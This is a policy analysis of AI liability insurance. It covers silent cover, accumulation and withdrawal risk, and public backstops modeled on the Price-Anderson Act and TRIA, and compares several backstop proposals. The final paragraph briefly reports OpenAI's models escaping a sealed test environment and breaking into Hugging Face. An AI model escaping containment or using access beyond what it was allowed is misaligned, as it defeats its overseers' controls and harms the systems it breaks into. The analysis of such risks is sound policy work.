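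A change in legal doctrine could also produce many claims at once. Trout and colleagues list such changes among the sources of accumulation, and note that unexpected ones helped bring American liability insurance close to collapse in the 1980s. Silent cover adds to this risk because many policies share ISO's wording. If an appellate court ruled that this wording covers a kind of AI harm, the ruling could affect thousands of policies that insurers had not priced for it.

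For now, specialist insurers control accumulation by setting low limits and excluding failures of the underlying model. This exclusion leaves the customer with the losses it can do least to prevent. It is also hard to apply, because if a chatbot cites a refund policy that doesn't exist, the fault may lie with the model, the instructions the business gave it, or the documents it retrieved. The insurer would need detailed logs to find out. Without them, the insurer and customer would still be in dispute, but over what caused the loss instead of over silent cover.

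### Sudden withdrawal

Trout argues that a large AI loss could lead insurers to exclude AI all at once, as they did with terrorism. Trout puts insurers' losses from the September 11 attacks at $32.5 billion, while Insurance Business' *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply* puts them at more than $40 billion (the difference may be inflation). After the attacks, many insurers restricted terrorism cover or stopped selling it. Bank loans often required such cover, so major construction projects and commercial flights stopped until the government stepped in.

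For AI to follow the same course, insurers would have to discover large losses under policies they hadn't priced for AI and add exclusions when those policies came up for renewal. Businesses would then have to stop using AI because they couldn't insure it, which is the least certain step. Lenders had required insurance as a condition of their loans, whereas the AI argument relies on companies' purchasing departments rejecting uninsured systems. Some probably would, since many businesses already ask suppliers for proof of insurance. But OpenAI and Anthropic have kept growing even though, as Trout notes, they can't buy enough cover for their existing lawsuits. A small firm with nervous customers might find it harder to operate without cover.

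Trout and colleagues estimate that an AI disaster with about $100 billion of direct damage could cost the United States several trillion dollars of output over five years. They cite two studies of hypothetical cyber attacks, published by the University of Cambridge's Centre for Risk Studies in 2014 and 2015 (the second with Lloyd's), but did not model an AI disaster. In a later chapter, they give the trillions as the combined loss for North America and Europe. Insurance Business describes the figure as a scenario, not a forecast. It also reports that some people in the industry find the warnings overstated and note that AIUC would gain from the growth of specialist AI cover.

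The report's own figures for 2001 suggest a much smaller effect. Trout and colleagues put the total cost of the attacks at about $150 billion in 2026 dollars, roughly 2.7 times the $56 billion direct loss of life and property. At that ratio, $100 billion of direct damage would lead to a total cost of about $270 billion. A total of $3 trillion would require a ratio of 30. Most of the indirect cost in 2001 came from frightened consumers, and the withdrawal of insurance added somewhat to that cost.

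The ratio may be higher for AI. The government intervened after 2001, and Trout and colleagues argue that the American economy now depends heavily on AI succeeding. By one estimate they cite, AI-related companies have produced about three quarters of the S&P 500's returns since ChatGPT appeared. A disaster that destroyed investors' confidence could be extremely costly, but most of the cost would come from falling share prices and cancelled investment. Better insurance might reduce these losses by preventing the disaster, but it could not pay for them.

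AIUC also estimates that if there is no disaster but poor insurance slows the adoption of AI, the United States would lose about $200 billion over a decade. It started from the International Monetary Fund's forecast that AI will raise American output by 5.4% in ten years, or about $1.97 trillion. It then assumed that insurers could move the country's score on the fund's index of AI preparedness from 0.77 down to 0.71 or up to 0.79, and scaled the gain in proportion. The $200 billion is the difference between those two outcomes. AIUC chose these scores without measuring how much insurers affect them. The drop of 0.06 is a lot to attribute to insurance, because it would use up nearly a quarter of the range of the component for regulation and ethics.

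### Whether the market will close the gap unaided

The worry may be exaggerated. Allianz's *AI Risk* describes AI losses as still comparatively low, but warns that losses tend to lag behind a technology's adoption and can then grow quickly. AIUC, which has no commercial reason to play down the danger, found that its index of AI incidents roughly doubled each year from 2023 to 2025, while its index of AI use grew by about 350% a year. Incidents per unit of use therefore fell by about 80% over that period. AIUC warns that the data are noisy, cover only three years and don't measure how severe the incidents were. An insurer also pays for incidents, not for the rate per use, so a falling rate doesn't protect it if a customer's incidents double each year while the premium stays the same.

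About a decade ago, insurers discovered that ordinary policies contained "silent" cyber cover they had never meant to sell (Regulation Tomorrow, *Silent AI risks finally make some noise*, 2026). In 2019, Lloyd's ordered its underwriters to state whether each policy covered cyber losses. Trout and colleagues want regulators and Lloyd's to set a similar deadline for AI. This would settle many disputes in advance, but an insurer can comply by excluding AI losses that its policies might otherwise have covered.

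Customers seem willing to pay for better coverage. In the Geneva Association's survey, more than 90% saw a need for AI insurance, and over two thirds said they would pay at least 10% more in premiums for it. However, people often overstate what they would pay when the question is hypothetical, and the survey doesn't establish that an extra 10% would be enough to cover the losses.

Cyber insurance shows that a market can grow for years and still leave most losses uninsured. Trout and colleagues report that cyber insurance covers only 28% of an insured business's losses from an average breach. (The Geneva Association's 92% figure is based on a narrower set of losses.) Insurers pass about half of all cyber premiums to reinsurers, an unusually large share, which suggests they are still reluctant to hold the risk themselves.

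Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, who have studied cyber insurance, argue in an article Trout quotes that liability insurers are unlikely to price AI cover in ways that encourage firms to reduce the risk. CSIS reaches a similar view of the cyber insurance market, which took about 20 years to mature and never developed good ways to verify what customers were doing. Trout describes cases in which insurers made matters worse by supplying lawyers who kept investigators from sharing their findings with the attacked company, to avoid creating evidence of negligence.

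Trout is more hopeful, because cyber insurers now scan customers' systems continuously and require precautions such as multi-factor authentication. But Trout and colleagues think insurers could have spread such precautions much earlier and lessened the surge in ransomware that sharply raised premiums in 2020 and 2021. Trout also notes that cyber insurance is profitable even though pricing is crude, because a customer's size and industry predict losses well enough on average. Such pricing helps insurers stay solvent, and higher premiums may discourage some risky activity. But it also lets insurers make money without finding out which customers are careful, which is close to what Schwarcz and Wolff fear.

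AIUC's coalition thinks AI policies with limits in the billions could be possible by 2030, but only if competing insurers share incident data, agree on policy wording and jointly study how failures spread. Each insurer has a reason to keep its claims data to itself, because pricing a new risk better than its rivals lets it take their best customers. Trout and colleagues reply that AI changes too fast for old data to be worth keeping private. That may be right, but cyber insurers also faced a fast-changing risk, and the major ones didn't form a partnership to share their data until 2021.

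## Public backstops for catastrophic AI losses

Even if insurers share their data and raise their limits into the billions, some AI losses may be too large for them to cover, or too likely to hit many policyholders at once. With a public backstop, a government commits in advance to bear or share losses above a set level. The United States has one for nuclear accidents and another for terrorism, and most proposals for AI borrow from one or both.

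### The nuclear backstop

Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957, when private insurers were unwilling to cover commercial nuclear power on their own. According to Trout and colleagues, private insurance under the act pays victims roughly the first $500 million. If that runs out, the country's reactor operators share the next $13 billion or so, whoever caused the accident, which comes to about $130 million for each of roughly a hundred reactors. The operators pay only after an accident, so the $13 billion is not held in a fund beforehand.

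Trout and colleagues assign everything above that to the government, but the statute is less definite. It caps liability at the sum of the two layers. If the damage exceeds the cap, Congress must review the accident and take whatever action it finds necessary to compensate the public in full. Congress could hardly refuse to pay at all, but it has not fixed how much it would pay or when.

If AI developers had a scheme with the same layers, a faulty update to a widely used model might disrupt hospitals, payments and power supplies, causing $60 billion of losses. Private insurers would pay $0.5 billion and the developers together would pay $13 billion. Nobody would have a fixed duty to pay the remaining $46.5 billion, more than three quarters of the loss. If five developers shared the $13 billion, each would owe $2.6 billion, twenty times a reactor's share.

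The protection gap would be $46.5 billion if the industry layer counts as insurance, and $59.5 billion if it counts as the developers' own money. Any relief Congress approved afterward would help the victims but would not change either figure.

### The terrorism backstop

Congress passed the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act (TRIA) in 2002, after insurers had withdrawn terrorism cover following the September 11 attacks. The law requires insurers to offer this cover to businesses, and in return the government shares the largest losses. It works in six steps:

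1. The Treasury secretary certifies the event as an act of terrorism. Insurance Journal gives the minimum loss for certification as $5 million.
2. The industry's losses must pass a trigger of $200 million.
3. Each insurer pays a deductible, equal to 20% of its previous year's premiums in the kinds of insurance the law covers.
4. Above the deductible, the government pays 80% and the insurer 20%, as Hermann explains in *The TRIA Challenge Revisited*.
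5. A cap applies once insured losses for the year reach $100 billion. Beyond it, neither the government nor an insurer that has met its deductible owes more.
6. The Treasury recovers much or all of its spending through surcharges on later commercial premiums if total insured losses stay below a statutory threshold, according to Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit (2026).

TRIA would not cover the $60 billion accident. The Treasury secretary can certify only acts meant to coerce the American population or influence the government, and a faulty update is not such an act. Even a hostile attack might not qualify. Hermann reports that the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, studied cyberterrorism in 2025. It found that many cyberattacks may not be violent or dangerous enough, may not show a clear intent to coerce, and may not meet the law's rules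 on where the damage occurs.

Suppose insurers had covered the whole $60 billion and their TRIA deductibles came to $20 billion. After an accident, they would pay the full $60 billion. If terrorists had sabotaged the model and the Treasury secretary certified the attack, the government would pay 80% of the $40 billion above the deductibles.

| $60 billion loss | Insurers | Developers jointly | Government | No fixed payer |
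|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price-Anderson's layers | $0.5 billion | $13 billion | no fixed sum | $46.5 billion |
| TRIA, accident | $60 billion | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| TRIA, certified terrorism | $28 billion | 0 | $32 billion before surcharges | 0 |

TRIA reimburses insurers only for claims they owe, so a business whose policy validly excludes the loss would get nothing from the program, even after a certified attack.

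No event has triggered TRIA, which expires at the end of 2027. The Senate voted unanimously on September 28 to extend it to 2034 (Hemenway, *Full Senate Passes Measure to Reauthorize Federal Terrorism Insurance Backstop*, 2026). The House had passed a different renewal bill in June by 373 votes to 15 (Recamara, *Senate committee clears TRIA extension as brokers flag market uncertainty*, 2026), and is due to consider the Senate's version on December 8 (Newsroom America, *House to Vote on Postal Facility Namings, Stock Trading Ban*, 2026). The House bill that Hermann describes would set deadlines for certifying an attack and raise the minimum loss to $10 million in 2029. None of the changes Hermann lists concerns AI.

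### The argument for an AI backstop

The argument for a similar commitment on AI has four premises:

1. Some AI losses would exceed what private insurers can or will cover.
2. The government would pay for much of such a disaster anyway.
3. A commitment priced in advance is better than an improvised bailout.
4. Layers and conditions can keep AI companies careful even with the government standing behind them.

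**Private capacity.** The insurance industry could absorb a $60 billion loss, since insurers covered $107 billion of natural catastrophe losses in 2025. But they are unlikely to commit that much to a risk they can't price and whose losses may all occur at once. Investors could supply some of the money by buying catastrophe bonds, which pay high interest, but they lose their principal if a specified disaster happens. Trout and colleagues note that these bonds provide only about 0.5% of cyber cover, and that someone would still have to assess the risk, which is costly.

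One objection to a backstop is that nobody knows how large AI losses will be. The insurance law scholars Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey expect fears about insurability to prove exaggerated. CSIS replies that if they are right, the backstop will never trigger and so will cost nothing. But a promise to pay has a cost even in years when nobody calls on it. If the $60 billion accident has a 1% chance of happening each year, a promise to pay the top $46.5 billion costs taxpayers an average of $465 million a year. CSIS gives a better answer elsewhere in the same paper, where it advises Congress to collect loss data first and warns that a backstop without them would be "authorized in the dark".

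**Bailouts and subsidies.** *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) argues that governments cannot credibly promise to withhold help from a critical industry or from disaster victims. Taxpayers therefore already carry some of the risk without charging for it, and an AI company that expects a rescue has less reason to take care. The premise is stronger for victims than for companies, because a government could compensate the injured and still let the developer's shareholders lose their entire investment.

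A formal backstop could make this moral hazard worse if the government provides it for free. TRIA charges insurers nothing in advance. A House committee voted 49–2 against an amendment that would have cut the federal share to 70% and ordered a study of an annual fee. Trout and colleagues call the programme a straight subsidy and cite evidence that it has created moral hazard. CSIS repeats the point from their report, so it is not independent evidence. Carpenter and colleagues, however, cite the Congressional Research Service's 2019 conclusion that the programme had strengthened the private market for terrorism insurance. Both could be right, since a subsidy can expand a market and weaken precautions at the same time.

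Moral hazard would probably matter more for AI than it does for terrorism. A developer decides how thoroughly to test a model and when to release it, whereas the owner of an office tower can save money on guards but doesn't decide whether terrorists attack. A government can respond to this problem by charging for the cover, but only if it commits to providing it before a disaster.

Trout and colleagues suggest that if the government committed in advance to backstopping catastrophic AI losses, it could demand security measures, disclosure and premiums in return. It could also give insurers summary scores from classified tests of AI models, for example on whether a model helps people build biological weapons, which no private evaluator could produce. Insurers would also have less reason to withdraw suddenly after a disaster.

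A government offering a backstop for AI losses would have to define in advance which disasters it will pay for. Unclear definitions can lead to long, costly disputes, as the pharmaceutical company Merck found after the NotPetya malware struck its computers in 2017. Its insurers refused to pay, arguing that the attack fell under an exclusion for acts of war. CSIS puts the amount in dispute at about $1.4 billion. Merck won in the lower courts, and an appeal court upheld the result in 2023. The parties settled in January 2024, more than six years after the attack and the day before New Jersey's Supreme Court was to hear the case.

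CSIS concludes that Congress should define in advance what kind of AI failure qualifies, how large the total loss must be, and which official certifies it. The loss threshold and the certifying official are easy to specify, but the kind of failure is much harder. If criminals use a model to write malware that causes $60 billion of damage, the model may have worked exactly as its developer intended. A broad definition would make taxpayers responsible for nearly any large cyberattack, since attackers now routinely use AI, and a narrow one would invite years of litigation like Merck's. An improvised bailout avoids this problem because Congress can examine the event before deciding. Price-Anderson keeps some of that freedom by leaving compensation above its cap to Congress.

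Under the Price-Anderson Act, every operator loses money if any operator has a large enough accident, so each has a reason to watch the others. Trout and colleagues credit Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, an insurer owned by the nuclear companies it covers, with helping the industry police itself. Government fees have done less to encourage safety. Trout found that the fee for federal indemnity was a plant's maximum power output times a fixed multiplier, so an operator could lower it by building a smaller plant but not by running the plant more safely.

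CSIS doubts that the nuclear model transfers easily to AI. There are few reactors, they stay in one place, and a single federal agency monitors them all. An accident at one plant causes one local loss. Tens of thousands of organisations run millions of AI deployments with no common regulator, and a single defect could cause losses at thousands of these organisations.

Supporters can reply that there are even fewer leading developers than reactors. Trout would make developers alone liable for catastrophic harm, so the government would need to deal with only a handful of companies. This works well for a defect in the model itself but badly if a hospital connects a sound model to the wrong patient database, because the hospital could have prevented the harm and the developer may not even know about the connection. Making only developers liable would weaken the hospital's reason to check. Trout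 and colleagues note that a developer could still recover money from others after paying the victims, which would restore some of that incentive, but the developer would first have to find out who was at fault.

### The proposals compared

Trout's 2024 proposal would make the government the insurer. Developers that used more than a certain amount of computing power to train a model would have to join and pay a fee for each training run. If experts put the chance that a new model causes a $60 billion disaster at one in 1,000, a fee equal to the expected loss would be $60 million, and halving the risk would save the developer $30 million.

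The estimates would come from a regular survey of experts, including the developers. Each expert would estimate the risk and predict how the others would answer, and would earn more if their answer proved more common than the group had predicted. This method, the Bayesian Truth Serum, rewards honesty as long as the experts expect most others to be honest. Developers would have a reason to understate the risk, so Trout suggests ignoring a developer's own answers when setting its fee. Trout acknowledges that the method needs more testing.

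The fees would help pay for safety research, and the government would provide larger top-ups for projects that several developers support. Under the standard formula, a project that receives $1 million from each of four developers ends up with $16 million, while a project that receives $4 million from one developer gets no top-up.

In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) proposes private insurance instead. Governments would require the major developers to insure against catastrophic risks, ideally through a single specialised mutual, an insurer owned by its customers. Competing insurers have sometimes underpriced risks to win market share, which a single mutual would have no reason to do. The mandate would also bar pure captives, because a developer that insures itself has nobody else checking its work. Trout had by then joined AIUC, the specialist AI insurer, but the company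 did not fund the research.

The AIUC-led coalition's report combines several of these ideas. It sketches a tower in which private insurers, a developers' mutual and catastrophe bonds could all provide cover, and the government absorbs the excess. It also suggests that if a disaster bankrupts the responsible developer, other developers could share the unpaid liability. The report gives no dollar amounts for its AI tower and labels the proportions as illustrative. However, CSIS attributes specific AI figures to the coalition: $500 million of private cover and an industry pool in the low tens of billions. These are close to the figures that Trout and colleagues give for nuclear power.

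CSIS's own plan starts with a federal database of AI incidents, followed by a national map of what insurers exclude. The decision on whether Congress needs a backstop, and how large it should be, would come after both. CSIS calls the backstop "TRIA-style" early in the paper, but in its recommendations it prefers Price-Anderson's structure, which, unlike TRIA's, has a layer that AI developers would pay for.

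The nonprofit Fathom sponsored the CSIS paper and developed the idea of licensed organisations that verify AI systems, which the paper also recommends. A Fathom staff member co-wrote the coalition's report, so the two reports' agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent.

Carpenter and colleagues propose that the Treasury run a yearly exercise for AI like the one it already runs for terrorism. Their proposal includes no payments. In the terrorism exercise, the Treasury describes a disaster and insurers estimate what it would cost them and the government. The 2026 scenario has terrorists crash a hijacked cargo plane into data centres in Virginia and attack a large cloud provider with malware. All but the smallest insurers must take part, and at least 90% of those the Treasury asks respond. An earlier scenario, an attack on nuclear power plants, produced estimated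 losses of more than $240 billion, over twice TRIA's annual cap.

The whole terrorism programme costs $4 million to $7 million a year to run, so the exercise would be cheap. But the exercise only estimates how much a disaster would cost, and a fair premium also depends on how likely the disaster is. Trout's survey could supply the probabilities, though these would still be opinions. Insurers might also leave out losses that their policies exclude, and those could be much of the total for AI.

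| Proposal | Who pays for a disaster | When they pay | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government indemnity (Trout, 2024) | Government, with fees from developers | Fees before each large training run | Compulsory above a computing threshold; fees rise with risk |
| Insurance mandate (Trout, December 2025) | Developers, through a specialised insurer or mutual | Premiums in advance | Catastrophic risks only; no pure captives |
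| Layered scheme (Trout and colleagues, July 2026) | Insurers, developers and investors, then government | Government pays only above the private layers | Could include security rules, disclosure and premiums |
| Staged backstop (CSIS, September 2026) | Insurers and developers, then government | Congress prepares now and sets the terms once it has loss data | A defined failure, loss threshold and certifying official |
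| Yearly loss estimates (Carpenter and colleagues, August 2026) | Nobody; the exercise only produces estimates | Every year, before any disaster | Insurers must take part |

The proposals are partly compatible. A government could start the loss estimates next year, use them to set the size of a developers' mutual, and postpone any promise of public money until the mutual exists. Promising public money first would be riskier, because developers with a free guarantee would have little reason to build a mutual.

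### Losses that nobody could pay

No scheme can insure against human extinction, because nobody would be left to pay a claim or receive one. Trout describes governments, like companies, as "judgment-proof" in this case, meaning no court could make them pay for the harm. A fee that developers pay in advance could still discourage them from taking the risk, but it would work as a tax, not as insurance.

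Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, has proposed using the courts instead. In Trout's summary, a developer that caused a smaller harm would pay punitive damages if that harm was correlated with an uninsurable risk. Suppose an AI agent does $2 million of damage in an incident that had a one in 1,000 chance of becoming a $60 billion catastrophe. The court would award the victim $2 million and add $60 million in punitive damages for the risk of catastrophe. The developer would therefore pay before a catastrophe that could bankrupt it or stop the courts from functioning.

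Trout objects that this would be an unprecedented use of punitive damages and might violate the constitutional right to due process. Suitable near misses may also be hard to find, and juries would have to guess at the probabilities, so developers might consider lawyers a more reliable use of money than safety work. These are serious problems, but the rival scheme Trout argues for needs equally uncertain probabilities. The main difference is that experts in that scheme would estimate them before a model existed, whereas a jury would at least have a real incident to examine.

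Insuring smaller losses might also reduce the risk of catastrophic ones if both have the same causes. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, they first escaped from a sealed test environment. An insurer that had to pay for such break-ins could insist on better containment, which might also help against a far more dangerous model. But an insurer with a $50 million limit pays $50 million whether the loss is $60 million or $60 billion. It gains almost nothing from a precaution that prevents only the worst disasters, so a government that wants such precautions would have to require them or charge developers for the risk.
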